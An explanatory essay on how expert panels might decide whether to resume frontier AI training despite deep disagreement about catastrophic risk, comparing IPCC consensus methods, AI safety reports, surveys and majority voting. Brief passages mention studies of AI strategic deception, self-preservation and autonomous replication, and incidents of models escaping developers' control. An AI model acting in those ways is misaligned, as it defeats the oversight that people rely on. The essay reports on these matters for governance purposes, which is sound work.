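# How an expert panel can decide when AI researchers disagree deeply about catastrophic risk

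## What the panel must decide and how far apart the experts are

An expert panel is a group of specialists that a government, company or international body appoints to judge a question before acting on it. Regulators use such panels for medicines, reactors and chemicals. A panel on artificial intelligence (AI) would face an unusual difficulty, because researchers who know the same systems and have read the same papers put the probability of catastrophe anywhere from almost zero to near certainty. Their estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 0.1% and 10% are two orders of magnitude apart.

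Suppose governments have halted the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, or have capped the computing power a developer may use in one training run. A developer now asks to resume. It offers to let outside evaluators test the model at fixed points, to stop the run if they find certain dangerous abilities, and to keep the finished model on secured machines until a further review. The panel must give a verdict of yes or no on resuming under those terms.

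The case is hypothetical but plausible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states hold back AI that far exceeds human ability. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If a halt is meant to be temporary, somebody must decide when it ends.

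A panel can deliver a survey of the evidence, a probability or a verdict, and a commissioner who wants one of these can easily end up with another. A survey sets out what researchers have found and how strong the evidence is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) surveyed the evidence for loss of control, the scenario in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. They graded 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses. They add that the phrase is not a probability. One expert who accepts all their grades could still estimate the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 0.1%, and another at 20%. A verdict also requires a view of how much risk is worth running, so two members who both estimate 2%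 may vote in opposite ways.

Institutions have four main ways to get an answer from a divided group. For a consensus report, the members draft a single text and revise it until all or nearly all of them accept it. The International AI Safety Report is written this way. In a majority vote with published dissents, each member votes yes or no, the majority's answer becomes the verdict, and members who reject it sign and publish their reasons. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting estimates and reasons, often in several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of it with 272 experts. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates, and then look for ways to answer them. Only the vote produces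 a verdict directly. The other methods produce a text, a set of numbers or a list of open questions, which somebody still has to turn into a yes or a no.

### How far apart the estimates are

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Yoshua Bengio, who shared that award with LeCun, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). These estimates cover different events over different periods, and people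 who volunteer a figure in public are not a representative sample of experts, so surveys are a somewhat better guide to how far apart experts are.

The newest survey figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions) and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. Respondents answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical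 tasks by then. The median expert answered as follows.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. An expert's view of how fast AI will progress can therefore shift a short-run estimate by an order of magnitude. Medians also hide how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions in LEAP's earlier waves, roughly half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

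Forecasters can think a catastrophe is unlikely and still expect AI to cause serious harm. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. The disagreement is mostly about whether harm on that scale would grow into something thousands or millions of times worse.

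The most recent individual estimates from a large sample of AI researchers date from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and gave each of them one of three questions about extinction. The broadest asked for the probability, with no time limit, that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is about three times the median, which indicates a long tail of high estimates, and 47% of these respondents gave a probability of 10% or more.

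Another version of the question covered only extinction or disempowerment that results from human inability to control AI. Of the people who received this version, 51% answered 10% or more, a slightly larger share than for the broader question. A narrower event cannot be more probable, so this suggests that wording alone affects the answers.

Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 15% of those invited took part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the suspicion, but it cannot show what the 85% who did not take part think. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025,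 so the researcher estimates in circulation predate three years of very fast progress.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked participants for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report median estimates of 0.38% from superforecasters (95% confidence interval 0.10% to 0.75%) and 3% from AI experts (0.49% to 10%). According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, participants debated at length but the two groups hardly converged. The tournament set the pattern for later work, including LEAP and the project with 22 concerned and sceptical participants described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

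Some researchers object to asking for probabilities at all. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and masks the uncertainty normal in science. In June and July 2024, they asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing most worried them about AI, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%, while only 3% named existential risk. 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. These results help correct the impression that AI researchers think mainly about extinction. They are still consistent with the 5% median, because a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

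The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the choice of question. Before a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the broad 2023 question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. That audience was self-selected, unlike a panel, but whoever appoints a panel also largely determines the middle and spread of its estimates by choosing among safety researchers, engineers and professional forecasters.

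### Why evidence has not closed the gap

Surveys give little sign that experts' estimates of the danger have converged as AI systems moved from speculation to daily use. In 2022, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. News about what AI could do led them to bring that date forward to 2047 in the 2023 survey, but their median probability for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016.

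The experts are far apart partly because there are no past takeovers by superhuman machines from which to calculate a base rate. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Shendruk is right about where such numbers come from, but the objection applies equally to a figure of 0.01%. A panel that refuses to estimate the risk must still decide about the training run.

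Without frequency data, an expert has to reason through a chain of steps: whether sufficiently capable systems arrive, whether they have harmful aims, whether they escape control, and whether the result is irreversible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly splits the probability of AI catastrophe into four factors and observes that no one seems to have elicited expert estimates of them. Multiplying probabilities along such a chain helps explain why experts' overall estimates differ so much. An expert who gives each of four steps an 80% probability, assuming the previous steps have happened, arrives at about 41%. An expert who gives each step 10% arrives at 0.01%. The two have an ordinary disagreement at each step about whether it is likely or unlikely, but their final estimates differ by a factor of about 4,000.

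Experts disagree about what future AI systems will be able to do. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. But different views on capability can't fully explain the disagreement about risk. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at around 90%, yet their estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of eight. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster expected this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

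Experts are more deeply divided over how capable systems will tend to behave. Field found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which its owners can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other sees it as an agent that may acquire drives towards self-preservation and control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 for the statement that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, and academics averaged 2.9. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the gap is a rough estimate.

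Experiments have helped little here, and the review by Uuk and colleagues shows why. It covers eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help). They found some positive evidence for most of the eight, but strong evidence for none. Researchers had usually produced the behaviour in artificial settings, and no study did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. They add that responsible researchers may be unable to get better evidence on the most dangerous properties, because the convincing test of whether a system would escape and resist shutdown in the real world is to give it the chance.

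The same results change neither side's view, because a concerned expert sees warning signs that appear even in crude tests, while a sceptic sees behaviour that experimenters coaxed out of a model. The studies also cover only systems available by mid-2025, but the panel has to judge a model that does not exist yet.

Finally, experts differ over how quickly companies and governments will hand important work to AI, what access they will give it, and how well everyone else will respond when something goes wrong. According to 80,000 Hours, sceptics in the tournament tended to expect gradual change and a resilient society, while concerned participants expected abrupt shifts, and the groups also disagreed about humanity's ability to coordinate and regulate. A version of this dispute appears in the 2026 LEAP answers, where some forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before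 any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Laboratory tests of a model can't settle whether they are right, because that depends on how governments respond.

### Facts, definitions and values

Most of the disagreements described so far are about facts in a broad sense, including facts about the future. In *Why They Disagree*, a paper since revised, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tried to measure how much of the dispute is factual in this sense. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and classified the points where each pair diverged. Among root disagreements, those that would remain if the others went away, about 40% concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, 11% values and 4% definitions.

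The paper uses LeCun and Yampolskiy as its example of a disagreement about facts. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one. Evidence could in principle settle both questions, although on the second it might arrive too late to be useful.

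Experts' estimates can differ because they define catastrophe differently. Suppose an expert expects AI systems to take over every important decision while people live on in comfort. This expert might answer 30% on the 2023 survey, which counted permanent and severe disempowerment alongside extinction. With the same expectations about the future, the expert might answer 0.5% to LEAP's question, which requires the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. A panel will produce the same kind of gap if it lets each member define "catastrophe" privately. It can avoid this by defining the event in writing before anyone gives a number.

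Deciding what risk to accept requires value judgments. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth, a question no experiment can answer. Of two members who both estimate a 2% risk, one may vote to resume because advanced AI could cure diseases, while the other may believe that nobody is entitled to impose that chance of disaster on billions of people who never agreed to it.

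The 11% share that Koçak and colleagues found for values probably understates how much values would matter on a real panel, because podcast guests explain what they believe will happen and don't have to vote. Field asked experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, with options ranging from "never" to as fast as possible, and found little agreement between or within professional groups.

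### Nine members, nine estimates

A hypothetical nine-member panel illustrates the problem. Each member has estimated the probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe within ten years of training resuming under the developer's conditions. They have agreed to use LEAP's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, so differing definitions don't explain their disagreement. Their estimates are 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%.

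These figures follow a familiar pattern, with a cluster of low estimates and a long tail of high ones, though they don't come from a survey. The highest estimate, 40%, is 4,000 times the lowest, 0.01%, a difference of 3.6 orders of magnitude. That range is wide for a committee but narrower than the gap between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates. All nine members have read the same file, but nobody has told them how much risk is acceptable or what happens to the halt if they cannot agree.

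## Consensus reports

The nine members could try to write a text they would all sign. The best-known body that works this way is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988 to assess existing climate research for governments. The *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (2013) require its reports to be neutral on policy, so their authors never have to answer a question like the one about the training run.

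### How the IPCC agrees on a text

Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected officers of the IPCC's working groups choose the authors. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), the officers should aim for a range of scientific views and regions. The authors draft their chapters mainly from published research. Outside experts usually have eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and then governments and experts comment on a second. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who help keep it balanced and must not be its authors or reviewers. Afterwards the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see which objections the authors rejected.

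Governments then endorse the result at two levels. They "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials read, line by line. This takes a consensus of the member governments, according to *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016). Chapter authors attend to make sure the summary still matches the chapters. Governments only "accept" the chapters, which means they find them comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed each line (IPCC fact sheet, 2024).

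Even when a government approves a report's summary, it may not endorse the findings. Skea (2025), in *Aspiring to consensus*, a talk by the IPCC's chair, quotes a US statement on the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming. The US government said that accepting the report and approving its summary did not mean it endorsed the findings.

When a delegation rejects a sentence, the others first look for wording it can accept. Sometimes a footnote is enough. In a recent report on cutting emissions, for example, a footnote defines fossil fuels as "unabated" unless most of their emissions are captured, such as 90% or more of a power plant's carbon dioxide. If rewording fails, the IPCC's principles require the body to explain the differing views and, if asked, to record them. Scientific differences go in the report itself, and differences over policy or procedure go in the record of the meeting.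 In the 2007 report on cutting emissions, one footnote to a statement on the future share of nuclear power records that Austria "could not agree with this statement". Another records Tuvalu's objection to a reference to "low costs" in a passage on forests.

Those footnotes record governments' objections. Scientists in the minority are protected by a different rule. The IPCC's description of author roles (2024) requires lead authors to record views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus but that are "scientifically or technically valid". The lead authors themselves judge which views are valid. On catastrophic risk from AI, where each side tends to think the other's reasoning is poor, whether a minority view was recorded would depend heavily on who the lead authors were.

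IPCC authors also share a vocabulary for uncertainty, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The IPCC's *Technical Summary* explains that this vocabulary has two scales. Confidence is a judgement in words, from very low to very high, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

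Authors can overdo this. Skea's example is a sentence on national pledges containing the phrase "at least about as likely as not". A bigger problem for an AI panel is that the scale makes no distinctions below 1%, where four of the nine members' estimates lie. The member at 0.01% and the member at 0.5% would both have to write "exceptionally unlikely", although one estimate is fifty times the other.

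Sometimes governments fail to agree. By May 2025 they had failed at three plenary sessions to agree on a schedule for the IPCC's next round of reports, and they failed again that October, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Many wanted the reports finished in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to study them before approval. The IPCC limited the damage by adopting a stopgap that let work continue in 2026.

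A deadlocked AI panel would be in a different position. If the halt stays in force until the panel says otherwise, a member who wants it to continue can prolong it by withholding a signature. If the halt expires on a fixed date, a member who wants training to resume can let it lapse in the same way. The same issue arises with proposals to lift a ban only after "broad scientific consensus" that doing so is safe.

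### Who controls the text in AI

The International AI Safety Report is a looser consensus report than the IPCC's. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. A team of more than 30 wrote the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An advisory panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers used these comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the content.

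Nobody outside the writing team had to approve the text of the International AI Safety Report 2026, and no government could block any of it. This helps explain how the team published it in February 2026, only 13 months after the previous edition. The drawback is that readers can't tell which contributors agree with which claims. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors differ on some points, but the contents list has no section for dissents. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or even of the chair.

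The United Nations has its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to a UN FAQ, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Four months after their first meeting, the members published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They describe it as "a broad consensus" and say that no member is expected to endorse every point.

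This clause probably allowed 40 people from very different fields and countries to finish so quickly. It also lets any member later disown any sentence. If the panel on the training run used the same clause, all nine members could sign a report in favour of resuming, and the four who had doubts about that paragraph would never have to say so.

The two AI reports are not independent. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the International AI Safety Report. A government that finds the same judgement in both reports should give it somewhat less weight than it would give two independent opinions.

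### Three ways to write about a wide spread

When panel members' estimates differ by orders of magnitude, they can give the whole range in their joint report, say that experts disagree, or leave the quantity out.

The IPCC's 2007 report gave a range for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. It showed widely different results side by side, with their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues similarly present four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, from stagnation to accelerating progress, along with forecasts produced with the Forecasting Research Institute.

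They choose to report disagreement about loss of control: "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly." They write that some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. They trace the dispute to the familiar differences over AI's future capabilities, behaviour and deployment.

This passage is accurate and useful for a reader new to the subject, but it gives a panel member very little help in reaching a verdict. It includes no numbers or dates and doesn't indicate how many experts are on each side. The two camps might not even disagree about the probability. Of two experts who both put it at 0.1%, one could call loss of control implausible, while the other could say that a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction clearly deserves attention. The passage would also still be true if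 every expert raised their estimate tenfold.

Bengio and colleagues are firmer on the narrower point that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such a risk. A consensus text can deliver this kind of finding because tests provide direct evidence. But the finding rests on evidence published before December 2025. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length doubles about two or three times between December 2025 and December 2026.

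The UN panel's executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it doesn't give a probability or say how far the panel's members differ. Omitting a number that authors can't agree on can cause problems, as the IPCC's experience with sea level shows, though one could argue that false precision would be worse.

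### The missing ice

The West Antarctic Ice Sheet holds enough ice to raise the world's seas by about five metres. The IPCC's 2001 report judged that it would be stable until 2100, and gave a highly uncertain upper limit on how fast it could lose ice in the longer term. While the IPCC was drafting its 2007 report, new observations undermined the view that the ice sheet was stable in the short term. Glaciers on the Antarctic Peninsula had sped up after Larsen B, a floating ice shelf in front of them, broke apart in 2002. The computer models of the day did not reproduce this behaviour.

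The IPCC's 2007 *Summary for Policymakers* projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. According to a label on the table, the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", the process that had just surprised researchers. The accompanying text added that the upper figures would grow by 10 to 20 centimetres if the extra ice flow increased in step with temperature. The summary said that there was "no consensus" on the size of these effects, and that larger values could not be excluded but were too poorly understood to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound.

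Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that this had misled policymakers. Scientists had just learned that the ice was less predictable than they had thought, yet the published range was narrower than in 2001 and had a lower maximum. Part of the narrowing came from a change in how the IPCC treated uncertainty; according to a footnote in its summary, the 2001 ranges would have been similar if treated the same way. Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote that readers fix on whatever numbers they find, and that the caveats in the chapters were often cryptic in the summary or missing from it. They thought the IPCC could have used other methods where the models failed, including formal elicitation of experts' estimates.

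They also pointed to earlier projections of ozone loss. From 1974 onwards, scientists made these projections with models that left out certain chemical reactions, which most researchers had discounted. Some scientists worried about the omission, but the official assessments generally played it down until 1985, when researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, which turned out to be caused by those reactions. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested that the IPCC write its full assessments no more than about once a decade and commission shorter reports on special dangers in between, perhaps from competing teams.

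Five IPCC authors replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon, Alley and colleagues, 2008). They said the criticism contained "several misleading statements" and pointed to the passages where they had discussed the ice sheets in words. The report did contain everything a careful reader needed. In their *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered that text carries less weight than a table. People were already quoting 59 centimetres as the maximum without mentioning what it excluded. The critics had the stronger argument on this point, because the report was meant for officials who would read the summary and little else.

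It is less clear that the search for consensus was to blame. For *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed people involved and studied the documents. They found that the estimate was dropped mainly because of new data, and that changes to the writing teams and chapter structure made things worse. Their interviewees never mentioned pressure to agree. This finding is more credible because Oppenheimer had co-written the original criticism, although people may not notice such pressure or want to admit it.

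O'Reilly and colleagues also found that experts did not have to agree before publishing numbers. A different working group for the same 2007 assessment gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated its confidence in that range. The climate scientist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, reached a similar view in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). She blamed overconfidence in the 2001 report and would have preferred the authors to publish the full range of plausible outcomes.

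Others eventually supplied the missing numbers. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019) reports estimates that Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues collected from ice-sheet specialists under a fixed procedure and combined using a formula that other researchers have since disputed. For 5°C of warming by 2100, the combined median for the ice sheets alone was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. For 2200, the experts gave a 5% chance of more than 7.5 metres. Bamber and colleagues advised planners to consider a total rise of more than two metres this century. These numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier range of 18 to 59 centimetres, which covered several emissions scenarios and other sources of sea-level rise, but they suggest that ice alone could plausibly add three times what many readers in 2007 had taken for the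 maximum from all sources.

Willy Aspinall, one of the researchers, also criticised the IPCC report that followed in 2013. He told the University of Bristol's news service that looking only at its "likely" range could lead to a poor evaluation of the true risks. The IPCC's definition of "likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance that the outcome falls outside that range.

The IPCC's 2021 report gave a main range for sea-level rise and a separate warning about the tail. For very high emissions, the main range was 63 centimetres to 1.01 metres by 2100. The report added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, and attached low confidence to that figure, which drew on the elicitation by Bamber and colleagues and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. The IPCC had described this danger in words in 2007, but took fourteen years to put a number on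 it in its summary. An AI panel could use this format from the start by printing what its members agree on next to the high estimates that some of them hold, with each clearly labelled.

### Do consensus texts play down extremes?

Brysse and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the sea-level case was typical. They argued that climate scientists value restraint so highly that they tend to understate bad news, and called this "erring on the side of least drama". If they are right, and AI researchers do the same, a government should assume the danger is greater than a consensus report on AI suggests.

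Some evidence supports this. Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against mainstream climate science, cites satellite measurements showing that the sea rose by 3.2 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2011. The IPCC's best estimate for the same period was 2.0. Arctic sea ice also melted much faster in the summers of 2007 to 2009 than the average model had predicted. But both comparisons are with central estimates, and a report can get those wrong while describing the extremes well. In the Arctic, the models themselves underestimated the melting, and they would have done so without a committee.

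IPCC authors have also erred by overstating risk. They wrote in the 2007 report that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too soon. The claim appeared in a 938-page volume that governments had accepted without discussing each line. In January 2010 the IPCC's leaders conceded that the estimates were poorly substantiated and that the authors had not properly applied the IPCC's standards of evidence. More recently, a Dartmouth-led team concluded that one of the worst sea-level projections in the IPCC's latest assessment is highly unlikely, although SciTechDaily reports that the researchers still regard the loss of polar ice as dire.

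Nobody has drawn a random sample of consensus statements and compared them with what happened, so a list of examples on either side proves little. But the sea-level and ozone cases do suggest that authors tend to leave out of the headline figures whatever they can't yet model or agree on. In both cases the missing part was bad news. With AI, the most obvious candidates for omission are the high estimates, because they depend on systems that nobody has built yet. A writing team of mostly worried safety researchers might instead drop the estimates of 0.01% as not serious, which would make its report too alarming.

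Consensus works best where evidence accumulates. In 1995, the IPCC wrote only that the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". In its latest assessment, it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Because the earlier texts were so guarded, governments had reason to take the later one seriously. An AI panel would have far fewer years, but it could earn the same kind of trust on questions that tests can answer, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer or whether outside evaluators could stop a training run in time.

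### A sentence all nine could sign

Suppose the nine members try to state the overall risk in the IPCC's vocabulary, and someone proposes "A catastrophe is unlikely". "Unlikely" means at most 33%, so eight members can sign, including the one at 20%, but the member at 40% refuses. "Very unlikely" would also lose the member at 20%. The chair then suggests "A catastrophe cannot be ruled out", and all nine accept it. They would also have accepted it if all their estimates had been 0.01%, or if all had been 40%.

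They can do better by describing their own disagreement:

> "We were asked how likely it is that, within ten years of training resuming on the proposed terms, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Our estimates run from 0.01% to 40%. Four of us put the probability at 0.5% or less, and five at 2% or more. We could not agree on which estimate the evidence best supports."

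This is much more informative than saying that expert opinion varies, because it defines the event and the period, keeps both ends of the range, and shows how the members divide. All nine can sign without giving anything up, because signing confirms only that these are the estimates they hold.

Whoever commissioned the panel could sometimes act on such a report, depending on their risk ceiling, the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would allow training to resume. The decision is easy if every member's estimate falls on the same side of that ceiling. All the estimates are above 0.001% and below 50%, so a commissioner with the first ceiling would say no and one with the second could say yes. But if the ceiling is 1%, five members' estimates are above it and four are below, and the report they all signed gives no way to decide between them.

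## Majority votes with published dissents

A vote would give the commissioner the answer that the nine members' joint report could not. Five of the nine votes would decide the question, and the losing members would publish signed dissents. Appeal courts and central banks work roughly this way. The European Union now uses a majority vote in its oversight of AI, though the law behind it does not provide for dissents.

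### The EU's scientific panel

On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

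Article 90 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets the panel issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. An alert must name a contact at the company that provides the model, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it thinks relevant.

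The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires an alert to have the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60. Because the majority is of all members, not of votes cast, abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting no. An alert with 30 votes in favour and 10 against would fail. Asking the Commission to demand documents from a company requires the support of only a third of the members, or 20. The lower threshold is sensible because a needless request for documents does far less damage than a false alarm.

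The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the information arrives. The office then either closes the alert or uses its powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating the model and requesting specific measures from the company. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk, which places further duties on the company. The 60 experts therefore decide only whether to issue an alert and leave the response to officials.

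The regulation requires the panel to adopt and publish rules of procedure, including voting rules. These may allow a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. The rules will also determine whether an outvoted member may publish a dissent, but the European Commission's web page about the panel did not include them in early November 2026. Members also sign a declaration of confidentiality, so a dissenter could not publicly cite a company's unpublished test results.

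In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission would rely on alerts to monitor models until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But the Commission appointed the panel only two months before that date. Since then, members have discussed incidents in which AI models escaped their developers' control, and have contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about these incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes this work but mentions no alert. Neither does Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published a day earlier. The alert vote therefore appears to be untested.

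### When a majority knows more than its members

The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a question has one correct answer, an odd number n of people vote on it, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

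where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If p is above one half, P is higher than p and approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, P is lower than p and approaches zero.

If nine members are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time, so the panel does clearly better than any one member. That figure is the sum of the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes, which are about 25%, 25%, 16%, 6% and 1%. With sixty such experts, the chance that a majority of at least 31 is right rises above 90%. But if each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, and the commissioner would do better to ask one member at random.

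Nobody knows whether AI experts are more likely to be right than wrong on this question. There are no past verdicts on frontier training to score them on, and the verdict on this run would be hard to score too. If training resumed, it would probably end without catastrophe whether the risk was 0.02% or 2%. The theorem also requires a single correct answer for all voters, and two members who accept different levels of risk do not share one, even if they agree on every fact.

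A bigger problem is that the members' errors are not independent, because all nine have read the same file. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004), Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed that a majority's reliability is then limited by the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. Suppose the developer's safety tests point to the correct verdict 70% of the time, and each member reads the tests correctly 80% of the time. A single member is then right 62% of the time. If the members' errors were independent, a majority of nine would be right about 77% of the time by Condorcet's formula. Because the members share the same tests, the majority is right only 69% of the time. It almost always reads the tests correctly, but the tests are wrong 30% of the time, so adding more members could not raise its accuracy above 70%.

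Anyone appointing a panel gains little by adding a tenth person who has studied the same evaluations, but may gain a lot by adding someone with a different source of evidence, such as an engineer who has investigated break-ins at data centres. For the same reason, a second panel adds less when it shares members with the first. The overlap between the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel extends to the EU's panel, since Yoshua Bengio is also one of its 60 experts.

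### Why requiring unanimity can backfire

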